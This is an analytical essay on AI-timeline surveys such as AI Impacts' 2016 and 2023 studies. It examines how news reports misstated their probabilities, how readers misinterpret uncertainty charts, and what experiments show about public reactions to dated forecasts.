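People who volunteer a prediction in a book or interview usually have something striking to say, and reporters pass on the boldest predictions. Surveys like AI Impacts' avoid this bias by including people who would never have offered a date. Combining many answers also cancels some individual errors. In the 2022 tournament, median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, although extending past trends did at least as well. But combining answers can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone underestimated language models.

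The expected wait for HLMI has shrunk in every survey round, whereas it would have stayed constant if Platt's saying held. But the last two waits, 24 and 18 years, are both in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common. Respondents may have good reasons for those numbers, or they may have moved from one familiar-sounding number to another.

Hardly any past surveys are old enough to show whether expert forecasts are accurate, and Müller and Bostrom note that Michie published very little about an early one, his 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists.

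### From next year's tests to the 2040s

If AI keeps beating short-range forecasts, someone whose date for HLMI depends on how fast test scores rise has good reason to move that date earlier. The case for doing so is much weaker for someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what makes human work difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take several decades. A forecaster with his view can predict next year's test scores well and still keep the same long-range date.

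The 2016 milestones also show that progress can be fast in one area and slow in another, and the date of HLMI depends on the slowest area. If a forecaster expects machines to master office work by 2035 and physical work by 2050, her date for HLMI is still 2050 even if office work comes five years early. That date changes only if AI also speeds up robotics research. People who forecast early dates expect this to happen, but a coding test can't confirm it.

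The long-range forecasts have hardly been tested. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. A sceptic who had said 1% would have given a 99% chance that it wouldn't arrive, compared with 90% for the respondents, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

Short-run accuracy is also a weak guide to whom to believe on distant questions. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the 38 questions with known answers had about the same range of views on risks by 2100 as those who did worst. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasting, and found none either way.

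More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%. The 20-year probabilities from the 2016 survey can be checked against outcomes in 2036.

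## How news reports retell the surveys

News outlets covered the 2016 survey widely. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, recorded 137 news stories about the paper and ranked it the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to *Media*, Grace's list of her press coverage.

She lists 23 stories from that year, and only two of their headlines include the 50% chance. CTV News wrote "50/50 chance machines could beat humans at 'every task' in 45 years". Tech Republic also gave a 50% chance within 45 years, but for "every job", for which the survey's estimate was 122 years. New Scientist and ZDNet left the chance out: New Scientist wrote that AI "will be able to beat us at everything by 2060", and ZDNet wrote that truck drivers would be "out of jobs by 2027".

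### The wording of the abstracts

AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* describes most of the coverage as summaries of the findings. Much of what these summaries left out was also missing from the paper's abstract. Grace and colleagues wrote there that AI "will outperform humans in many activities", with examples such as "driving a truck (by 2027)", but gave no probability. The 50% chance appears only in the next sentence, which is about all tasks and all jobs.

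The date a news report gives for truck driving depends on which probability it uses. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent who was asked for years saw a 10% chance after five years, a 50% chance after ten and a 90% chance after 20. A report that left out the probability could therefore have given the date as "by 2021", "by 2026" or "by 2036" and still have summarised the same answers accurately.

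Four reports from 2017 repeat all six dates in the abstract: Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans*, an article in The Independent, the World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* and Big Think's *Here's when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus*. None gives a probability for these dates.

Three of the four outlets corrected a different mistake in the abstract, which lists surgery, dated 2053, among the things AI will do "in the next ten years". The Independent changed this to "in the near future", and the World Economic Forum and Big Think separated the later dates from the earlier ones. Readers can spot this mistake from the dates, but nothing in the abstract's list suggests that a probability is missing.

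The sentence about all tasks and all jobs is also easy to misread because the 50% chance appears only once, before the figures of 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs. The 50% applies to both figures, but the World Economic Forum kept it only for the first and reported that the experts "believed all jobs would be fully automated in the next 120 years".

Other details were hard to find even for a reporter who read the whole preprint. Grace and colleagues gave the months of the fieldwork and explained the two question formats only in the supplement. They never mentioned that the questionnaire told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. They wrote that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. In a blog post later that year, *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) reported that the median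 respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the milestones were more likely than not to be reached by then, depending on the question format.

The abstract of the 2023 survey is much better. Grace and colleagues gave a probability with every date, began the main forecast with "If science continues undisrupted" and wrote of occupations becoming "fully automatable", which describes what machines could do. They still left out that HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, and didn't say when people answered. AI Impacts gave the month, October, in its blog summary and noted that individuals "disagreed a lot".

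### Mistakes that reporters added

Some errors in the 2017 reports can't be blamed on the abstract. The Independent wrote that "10 per cent of the experts believe HLMI will arrive within nine years". The survey's 10% was an average probability. If ten people each gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, the average would be 10%, but none of them would believe that it was going to arrive. (The Forecasting Research Institute made the reverse mistake in 2025, when it reported a predicted share of votes as a chance.)

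ScienceAlert was unusual in reporting the 25–75% range, but it made both ends sound more certain than they were. It told truck drivers that there was "a slim chance" of competition from automated drivers in just over five years, and that they could be "fairly sure" of giving up the road to driverless trucks in just over 20. A 25% chance is the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, which few people would call slim. In the year given a 75% chance, there is still one chance in four that machines can't do the job. Even if they can, the survey had no question about whether haulage companies would have replaced their drivers.

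Axios reported that once machines can do every task better than people, they "will rapidly become superior to humans". Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues thought this unlikely, giving a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after HLMI.

*This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (Weller and Gould, 2017), a Business Insider article republished by the World Economic Forum, included a timeline graphic made by Business Insider. Weller and Gould told readers not to expect "a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027". This turns an even chance that machines could do the job into a firm prediction that no human will be doing it. They also wrote that AI could automate all tasks by 2051 and all jobs by 2136. The second date is correctly placed 120 years after the survey, but the first is 35 years after it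 instead of 45. Weller and Gould described the tasks likely to be automated within ten years as "rote, mechanical tasks", although their examples were translation and school essays.

Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* similarly changed the forecast for surgeons to "most surgery will be performed by robots" by 2053. Survey respondents estimated when machines could do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply. That date doesn't establish what share of operations robots will perform, because if most operations are routine, robots could perform most of them before they can do everything a surgeon does.

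#### A forecast about Go that nobody had made

ScienceAlert and Big Think reported that the experts had not expected AI to win at Go for another 12 years, or until 2027, and that it then won almost at once. ScienceAlert suggested that the experts might therefore be too conservative in general. But the paper's date for Go, 2034, assumes that the program trains on no more games than a human player does, so AlphaGo's victories don't show whether the forecast was accurate. ScienceAlert also dated the experts' answers to 2015, probably because they had been chosen from the authors at that year's conferences, but they answered later, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol.

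Lubin avoided this mistake in the Inverse article *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* by printing the full wording of 18 milestones, including the condition about training. According to AI Impacts, ZDNet also explained the condition, so its article was more careful than its headline about truck drivers.

### Eleven reports compared

The table below includes four reports on the 2023 survey. TIME's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) and an article on the technology site VentureBeat appeared soon after the preprint. The payments-industry site PYMNTS published *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* in October 2025, when the survey came out in a journal. The Spanish-language site ViveUSA covered the survey in November 2026.

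| Report | 50% chance | "Better and more cheaply" | Feasibility, not adoption | Undisrupted science | Date for all jobs | Spread of views | Month of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2017 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| The Independent, 2017 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| World Economic Forum, 2017 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
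| Weller and Gould, 2017 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| ScienceAlert, 2017 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Wrong year |
| Lubin, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Big Think, 2017 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Henshall, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Season only |
| VentureBeat, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Season only |
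| PYMNTS, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| ViveUSA, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

("Partly" means that a report gives the information for some forecasts but not others, or contradicts it elsewhere. For the spread of views, it usually means that the report mentions only the gap between researchers from Asia and North America.)

Ten of the eleven reports give the later date for all jobs, but most leave out information about what the dates mean. Only VentureBeat mentions the assumption about science, and only ViveUSA gives the month when people answered.

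All four reports on the 2023 survey give the 50% chance for HLMI, while two of the seven from 2017 never mention it. The 2023 paper's better abstract may have helped. But the reports come from different outlets and years and aren't a random sample of the coverage, so the comparison is weak evidence for that and can't show how common any mistake is. A clear abstract also doesn't guarantee a complete report, since three of the four reports on the 2023 survey left out the assumption about science even though the main forecast begins with it.

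VentureBeat follows the paper most closely. It explains what "feasible" means, gives both 50% years and repeats the researchers' warning that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. Its main mistake is to say that respondents "replied" with the definition of HLMI, which the researchers had written into the question.

TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, also mentions the assumption about science. But it reports that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2027, was "a decade earlier" than in the previous survey, which gave 2029. The writer may have confused the 10% date with the 50% date, which moved by 13 years. Henshall had given all four dates correctly in the same magazine.

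Of the nine headlines about the 2023 survey in Grace's list, six are about human extinction rather than timing, and five of those six give the 5% chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on that theme. Headline writers may find it harder to leave out a small probability than a 50% one. "Researchers say AI will wipe out humanity" would obviously misreport a 5% chance, whereas "experts say AI will beat us by 2047" sounds like an ordinary forecast.

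### Two-year-old answers presented as new

PYMNTS reported in October 2025 that researchers had released the largest survey of AI experts "this month". The journal version had just come out, but the experts had filled in the questionnaire in October 2023, and the preprint with the same main results had been public since January 2024. The article doesn't give the survey date, so a reader would naturally assume the answers were recent.

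This changes how readers understand several of the numbers. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 when that year was four years away. The article makes it seem as if they gave that estimate with only two years to go, which would be a much bolder claim. The article also says that the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved 13 years earlier "compared to 2022". Readers would think this shift took about three years, but the two surveys were only 14 months apart.

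PYMNTS could not have reported the newer date of 2042, because AI Impacts had not yet published it. But adding "in a survey from October 2023" would have prevented the misunderstanding.

The article also explains the gap between 2047 and 2116 in a way the survey doesn't support. It says experts did not expect full automation of all occupations until 2116, "highlighting a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". Both dates are about feasibility. Respondents may have been thinking about adoption, but that is only one of several possible reasons for the gap. The word "until" also suggests that experts ruled out anything earlier, when their averaged forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037.

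### A date for AI "taking control"

ViveUSA's article has "tomará el control" ("will take control") in its web address and opens by asking whether AI will soon replace humanity. It then says that specialists have predicted when this could happen and when AI could completely surpass human abilities. The specialists had made no prediction about replacing humanity. The survey asked when machines could do people's work, and people could remain in charge of machines that did all of it.

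ViveUSA corrects this further down in the article, so someone who sees only the link will miss it. The article explains that 2047 doesn't mean AI will take over the world then, and later repeats that the survey doesn't predict a date for machines to rebel.

The rest of the article is more careful than most of the 2017 reports. It gives the 50% chance for both dates and the 10% chance for all jobs by 2037, which it describes as "technically possible". It also correctly explains that machines able to do every task wouldn't necessarily make all jobs disappear at once. But ViveUSA presents this as the scientists' prediction, although the survey's questions about dates explicitly set adoption aside.

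However, AI Impacts had already published newer dates in September 2026, including 2042 for HLMI. A reader in November 2026 would have learned from ViveUSA that experts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 21 years, when the newest answers implied 16. The article gives October 2023 as the date of the answers, but a reader can't tell from this that a newer survey exists.

### What the better explainers leave unclear

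Lubin explains the 50% point better than the other 2017 reports. He tells readers that each date is when the forecast reaches a 50% chance and that the probability keeps rising afterwards. He also charts the wide range of HLMI forecasts and points out that at least a few experts thought it unlikely within the next century.

His list of dates still suggests more certainty than this explanation does. He writes that AI "will likely" beat humans at Angry Birds after three years and fold laundry after six, but an event with a 50% chance is no more likely to happen than not. In another question, Grace and colleagues used "about even" for chances of 41–60% and "likely" for 61–80%.

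Henshall does more than any of the others to show how much the experts disagree. He reports that 10% of them thought HLMI at least as likely as not by 2030, while 18% thought it wouldn't arrive until after 2100. Near the end, though, he shortens the first result to 10% believing that AI "might be able to do any task a human can by 2030". This is misleading, because someone who gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2030 also believes that it might arrive by then, so the share of experts who believed this must have been larger than 10%.

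Henshall also compares three ways of forecasting advanced AI, with a chart:

| Approach | What has to happen | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| A model by the research organisation Epoch, based on computing power | AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if people used it widely | 2033 |
| The 2023 survey of AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
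| A 2022 tournament with 31 superforecasters | The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | About 2070 |

He adds useful cautions, noting that Epoch's own researchers tend to expect slower progress than their model predicts, that experts have a poor record in forecasting politics, and that nobody knows whether superforecasters are accurate more than two years ahead. He also describes what each group was forecasting. But anyone who looks only at the three dates will probably take them as forecasts of the same event and conclude that superforecasters are simply more sceptical than AI researchers. Part of the difference could come from the questions, since Bostrom might recognise AGI years before or after machines can do every task more cheaply than people. Timing could also matter, because the superforecasters answered between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the researchers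 answered a year later.

Henshall's article never gives the survey's date for all jobs. The three dates he compares span 37 years, from 2033 to 2070, and he presents this as a difference between approaches. The two dates from the 2023 survey alone, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart. Readers who saw both could tell that the way a question describes human-level AI can matter more than whether researchers, superforecasters or a model answer it.

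An explainer can also go out of date while it stays online. Grace lists Max Roser's 2023 article on AI timelines for Our World in Data, a site that explains research with charts, among the coverage of the 2022 survey. By January 2024, a newer round had replaced that survey's forecasts. Readers who find such an article through a search need to know when the survey was done as well as when the article was published.

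## What readers without statistical training take from such charts

Readers who look at the surveys' own charts avoid the reporters' mistakes, but they can misread the charts too. Psychologists have studied how people read several of the same features, mostly in weather forecasts and bus arrival times. Those findings apply to AI forecasts only if people respond to both in much the same way, which seems likely for the layout of a chart but less likely for trust in the forecaster.

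### Two time scales in one chart

The milestone chart of the 2023 survey has 45 rows: 39 tasks, four occupations, HLMI and FAOL. Each row marks the 50% year from the 2023 survey and, for older questions, the one from 2022, to show how far the forecast moved. Grace and colleagues put eight distant milestones in one panel, with an axis marked 2050, 2100 and 2150, and the other 37 in a second panel, with an axis marked 2025, 2030 and 2035. Shifts that look equally long can therefore differ by a factor of about ten. For example, a five-year shift for a task in the second panel would look about as large as the 48-year shift for FAOL. The only reference to the different scales in the caption is the term "scale-adjusted".

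Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the paper closely enough to argue with its results, says he first thought the second of two charts had the same scale as the first, then noticed that it enlarged the left-hand side. He doesn't name the figure, but his description fits the milestone chart.

The order of the rows can also mislead readers. Grace and colleagues sorted them by how much the forecast moved, so a milestone near the top of a panel isn't necessarily expected sooner than one near the bottom. The chart shows only the 50% years, without bars like those in the 2016 chart. Only the caption explains the symbols, so anyone who copies the picture without it shares a list of dates with no explanation. The caption begins with the claim that many milestones "moved substantially earlier", although 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later.

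The survey's probability charts for HLMI and FAOL also have different time axes. The HLMI chart runs to 2100 and the FAOL chart to 2200. If both start in 2023 and are equally wide, the 50% point is about 31% of the way across the HLMI chart and 53% of the way across the FAOL chart. The wait for FAOL is almost four times as long as the wait for HLMI (93 years against 24), but it looks less than twice as long on the page.

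### A narrow band around a wide disagreement

On the HLMI chart, the confidence band around the 2023 curve is thinner than the one around the 2022 curve because more people answered, as the caption notes. A reader could easily conclude instead that researchers had come closer to agreeing. The band's width shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so nearly four times as many people make it about half as wide, even if they disagree as much as before.

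The band can be very thin even when opinions are far apart. Suppose the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 gave an average chance of 50% for some year, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The band would run only from about 48% to 52%, even though many of them would have answered 10% or 90%.

Statistical training doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), a paper on how people read such charts, cites work by Belia and colleagues showing that researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and error bars. It also cites Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, who studied how charts of "inferential uncertainty", or uncertainty about an average, can mislead readers about a treatment's effects. For example, if a drug gives patients two more good nights a month on average, a short error bar means that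 researchers know this average precisely, not that every patient gets two more good nights.

Grace and colleagues try to prevent the misreading by drawing a random selection of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the average. The lines show the disagreement but may exaggerate it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes an experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which people made shipping decisions from forecasts of ice thickness. Some saw many lines, each showing a possible outcome, while others saw a shaded fan, a box plot or a sentence giving the chance that the ice was more than a metre thick. Their decisions and best guesses did not differ consistently between formats, but the many lines made the forecast seem more uncertain.

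That result slightly favours Adamczewski's proposal to shade the middle half of the experts' forecasts instead. But his shading would show disagreement between people, whereas Mulder's fan showed possible outcomes for the ice. A reader of the HLMI chart could also mistake each thin line for a possible future, when it is one researcher's opinion about all possible futures.

### Ranges taken for definite events

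Joslyn and Savelli are most concerned about people who don't realise that a picture shows uncertainty at all. These viewers mistake a range of possible values for something that will definitely happen, which Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error. On the 2016 chart, where a bar runs from the 25% year to the 75% year, such a viewer might think truck driving will become gradually more automated between those two years. Her reading would be clear and consistent, and she would see nothing in the chart to correct it.

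Readers make a related mistake with hurricane maps. Ruginski and colleagues compared a map showing a single predicted path with maps showing a widening cone or a bundle of possible paths. People who saw the cone or the bundle, but not those who saw the single path, inferred that the storm would do more damage as time went on. The cone widens only because forecasters know less about later days. Readers might similarly take long bars on an AI timeline to mean a slow or especially large change, when the bars only show that the respondents were unsure or disagreed.

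Researchers can't easily tell how common the error is, because most experiments accidentally prevent it. The researchers tell participants beforehand that the chart shows uncertainty, or give this away by asking about "the chance that" something will happen. People who see a timeline chart on social media don't get these hints, so good scores in an experiment may overstate how well people understand the same chart elsewhere.

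People who see that a bar shows uncertainty can still misjudge it. Tak and colleagues found that most viewers of an uncertainty range imagined a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with values near the middle most likely. Viewers who were less comfortable with numbers imagined a flatter one. Neither shape suits the AI surveys, whose averaged curves tend to rise quickly and then flatten out. In the earlier example with three forecasters, the bar ran from year 11 to year 128, with the circle at year 36. The 25 years before the circle and the 92 years after it each held a quarter of the probability, so a typical year before the circle was almost four times as likely as one after it. A viewer who imagined a bell shape would expect the event around year 70.

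People also tend to call a forecast right if the outcome falls inside its range and wrong if it falls outside, even when the forecaster chose the ends of the range arbitrarily. This is a particular problem for the 2016 bars, since outcomes should fall outside a sound forecaster's bars half the time.

### Cumulative curves and dots

A different type of chart might work better. Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, tested nine displays on well-educated people with little or no technical background. Participants estimated the mean of an uncertain quantity, the chance that it was above a certain value, and the chance that it lay between two values. For an AI forecast, the last two tasks would be estimating the chance that HLMI arrives after 2061 and the chance that it arrives between 2040 and 2061.

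Ibrekk and Morgan found that no display was best for everything. Cumulative curves, the kind the AI surveys use, severely misled some people about the mean when shown alone. A "rusty" knowledge of statistics didn't help, and even people with good basic knowledge did less well than the researchers would have liked.

Cumulative curves did much better in an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), which Joslyn and Savelli also describe. Participants decided when to be at a bus stop. Some saw a single arrival time, some read a sentence that gave a probability, and others saw one of five graphs of when the bus might come. People with information about uncertainty made better decisions than those with only the single time. Cumulative curves and dot plots, in which more dots above a time mean a greater chance of arrival then, led to the best decisions overall. The sentence did about as well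 at some levels of probability, although it contained somewhat less information.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. A cumulative curve doesn't mark the mean, but it directly shows how likely an event is by a given time, which is also what most people need from an AI forecast. A truck driver who plans to retire in 15 years can find that year on the horizontal axis and read off the chance that machines will be able to do her job by then. She has little use for the mean, which a few very late answers can move by centuries.

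A dot plot would be harder to draw for AI than for a bus. All the dots for a bus fit on a phone screen because the bus will come soon. With 20 dots worth 5% each, the 2016 forecast for HLMI would have two dots before the end of 2025, eight between then and 2061, and ten for later or never. If the chart ended in 2061 and left out the last ten, HLMI would look certain to arrive by then. The designer would need a separate box for "after 2061 or never", which participants in the bus experiment did not have to interpret.

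Readers may not prefer the chart they understand best. Lorenz and colleagues asked people which climate graphic they found easiest to understand, then tested them on the content, for example by asking how many models projected cooler summers. People's preferences were largely unrelated to how well they did on the test. People also tend to prefer familiar formats, so a newspaper that let its readers vote might reject a chart they would have understood better.

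### Chances in words, numbers and colours

Replacing the chart with the phrase "likely by 2047" creates another problem, because readers interpret "likely" differently. Joslyn and Savelli cite research in which people took it to mean anything from 50% to 99%. Interpretations of "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%, so a headline that calls human-level AI "possible" by some year could leave two readers with probability estimates about 50 percentage points apart.

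Numbers work better than words, even for people with little schooling. In an experiment by Patt, Zimbabwean farmers chose crops and then spun a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or a dry year. Their choices became more profitable over repeated rounds. In several studies, Joslyn and her colleagues have found that people make better decisions when given a numerical chance than when given a single predicted value. This held equally for Americans with at most a high-school education and those who had been to college.

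In the weather experiments, people trusted a forecast more when it gave a numerical chance instead of a single value, and they lost less trust when it turned out wrong. This makes sense, since a dry day contradicts a forecast of "rain tomorrow" but not one of "a 70% chance of rain". These results may reassure an editor who worries that "a 50% chance" makes the experts look as if they don't know.

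Trust is less certain to work this way for AI forecasts. People see weather forecasts tested every day, and many already allow for errors. In one of Joslyn and Savelli's studies, people given a single temperature still expected some uncertainty, and they correctly expected more for later days. Readers have no similar experience with 30-year forecasts of technology. They may suspect that a 50% chance is a way of avoiding blame, and they won't find out for decades whether the forecasters were any good.

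Readers may also respond little to low probabilities, however well a chart displays them. Miran and colleagues compared colour-coded chances of a tornado with an ordinary warning area. The colours raised concern and protective action mainly where the chance was above 60%. Between 0% and 40%, people reacted much as they did to the ordinary warning. If people respond to AI forecasts similarly, they could respond least to the 10% chance of HLMI within four years, which some would consider the most important number in the 2023 survey.

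### What a date does to worry about jobs

The chart experiments measured whether people understood a forecast, while political scientists have asked whether a forecast about AI changes people's fears or what they want from the government.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2016 and 2019 surveys of AI researchers, came closest to testing how the public responds to AI timelines. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which gives the abstract of their paper, they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no timeline.

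UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a longer account of the study, reports that the study took place in March 2024, so the earliest date, 2026, was about two years away. The texts described experts' predictions that machines could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for measures such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

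People who read an earlier date were generally no more worried about job losses and no more in favour of any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups given a timeline were modestly more worried about losing jobs to technology than the group without one, but their policy views were the same. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption, but the result may also be due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, two groups could differ by five or six percentage points on a yes-or-no question even if the date had no effect.

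The university's headline overstates the study's findings. Menon and Zhang measured whether a date adds to people's worry, not whether people worry. Their participants also read a year with no probability, much like the readers of most 2017 news reports, so the study can't show whether "a 50% chance by 2060" would have affected them differently from "by 2060".

An earlier experiment also suggests that people pay little attention to dates. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation repeatedly asked Americans whether automation would create more jobs than it eliminated, without giving a time frame. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave randomly chosen groups four versions of an updated question to find out whether the time frame mattered (*Trend across time*). It concluded that Americans don't expect disruption of the labour market to increase with time. In the same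 report, GovAI (2019) found that the public put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years at 54%, so a date of 2030 would not alarm people who already expect it that soon.

#### Information without dates

Other experiments gave people information about automation but no timeline. Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the US and Germany. A majority saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings about the likely effects of automation reduced these concerns. It also shifted policy views in opposite directions, depending on what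 people had previously believed about the future of work, so an average across all participants could hide these shifts.

Political messages had clearer effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read none, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

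| Statement | Change in the share who wanted intervention |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic: fewer jobs, worse conditions | +6.7 points |
| Balanced: the future is uncertain | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic: new jobs, higher productivity | −2.6 points |

The balanced statement is the most relevant to AI timelines because people who read it were told that nobody knew how things would turn out. They became more likely to want intervention, so admitting uncertainty didn't make them indifferent. But people who read the balanced or the optimistic statement were about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also included policy promises, so the descriptions of the economy may not have caused all of these changes.

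Battiston and colleagues report that only 24% of people knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction. But they make a common mistake when they cite Frey and Osborne's estimate of exposure as a forecast of large-scale job losses in the near future.

Newer evidence suggests that the content of a text matters more than some of its wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. One question was whether AI would be at least as good as doctors at managing treatment in 10–20 years. Describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", changed people's views little or not at all compared with neutral descriptions. Articles that warned of severe dangers had a substantial effect, though only 97 people read those. Hou and colleagues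 measured opinions immediately after the reading, and because they excluded anyone who failed a reading test, their participants had read more carefully than most people read a news article.

None of these experiments tested whether readers understand what a 50% year means. A simple test would be to show one group "by 2047", a second "a 50% chance by 2047" and a third the survey's chart. Everyone would first describe in their own words what the experts expect, before seeing any question that mentions chance. They would then say how likely the experts think it is that HLMI will still not exist in 2048. Anyone who has understood the forecast should answer a little under 50%.

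### One row of the 2016 chart in words

Most of the problems with the 2016 chart come from information that a circle and a bar can't hold. Its row for HLMI could instead read as follows:

In May and June 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ignored tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They considered what would be possible, not what people would choose to use, and assumed that science would continue without major disruption. In 100 futures that match their average forecast, such machines exist by 2025 in 10 and by 2061 in 50. In the other 50, they come later or never. The researchers disagreed widely. In the average forecast of those who had studied in Asia, such machines exist in 50 of the 100 futures by 2046. For those who had studied in North America,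 the year was 2090.

The dates and regional figures come from Grace and colleagues, whose text gives the 10% and 50% points for HLMI. The 25% and 75% points, at the ends of the bar, appear only in the chart.

Counting futures also makes it easier to update the forecast. HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, so a reader can cross out the ten futures in which it had. Of the 90 that remain, 40 have HLMI by 2061, which is 44%. This calculation ignores everything else that has happened in AI since 2016, so it shows what the old forecast implies today rather than what anyone should now believe.

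| Change to the row | Basis |
|---|---|
| A chance with every date | Experiments with weather and buses: better decisions than with a single value |
| Numbers instead of "likely" | Experiments: people interpret "likely" as anything from 50% to 99% |
| A sentence instead of a bar | Partial: text did about as well as pictures for ice, and sometimes for buses |
| Futures out of 100 | Indirect: dot plots, which show chances as counts, worked well for buses |
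| The full definition and conditions | Judgement |
| The gap between groups of researchers | Judgement |
| The date of asking | Judgement |

The changes that rest on judgement correct errors that news reports have made, but no experiment described here shows that readers would notice or remember the added information. The imagined futures could also mislead readers into thinking that somebody ran 100 computer simulations. The new version of this one row takes more than 100 words, and the chart has over 20 rows, so a newspaper would need a full page to print them all. It could more easily print one row in full and leave out the rest.
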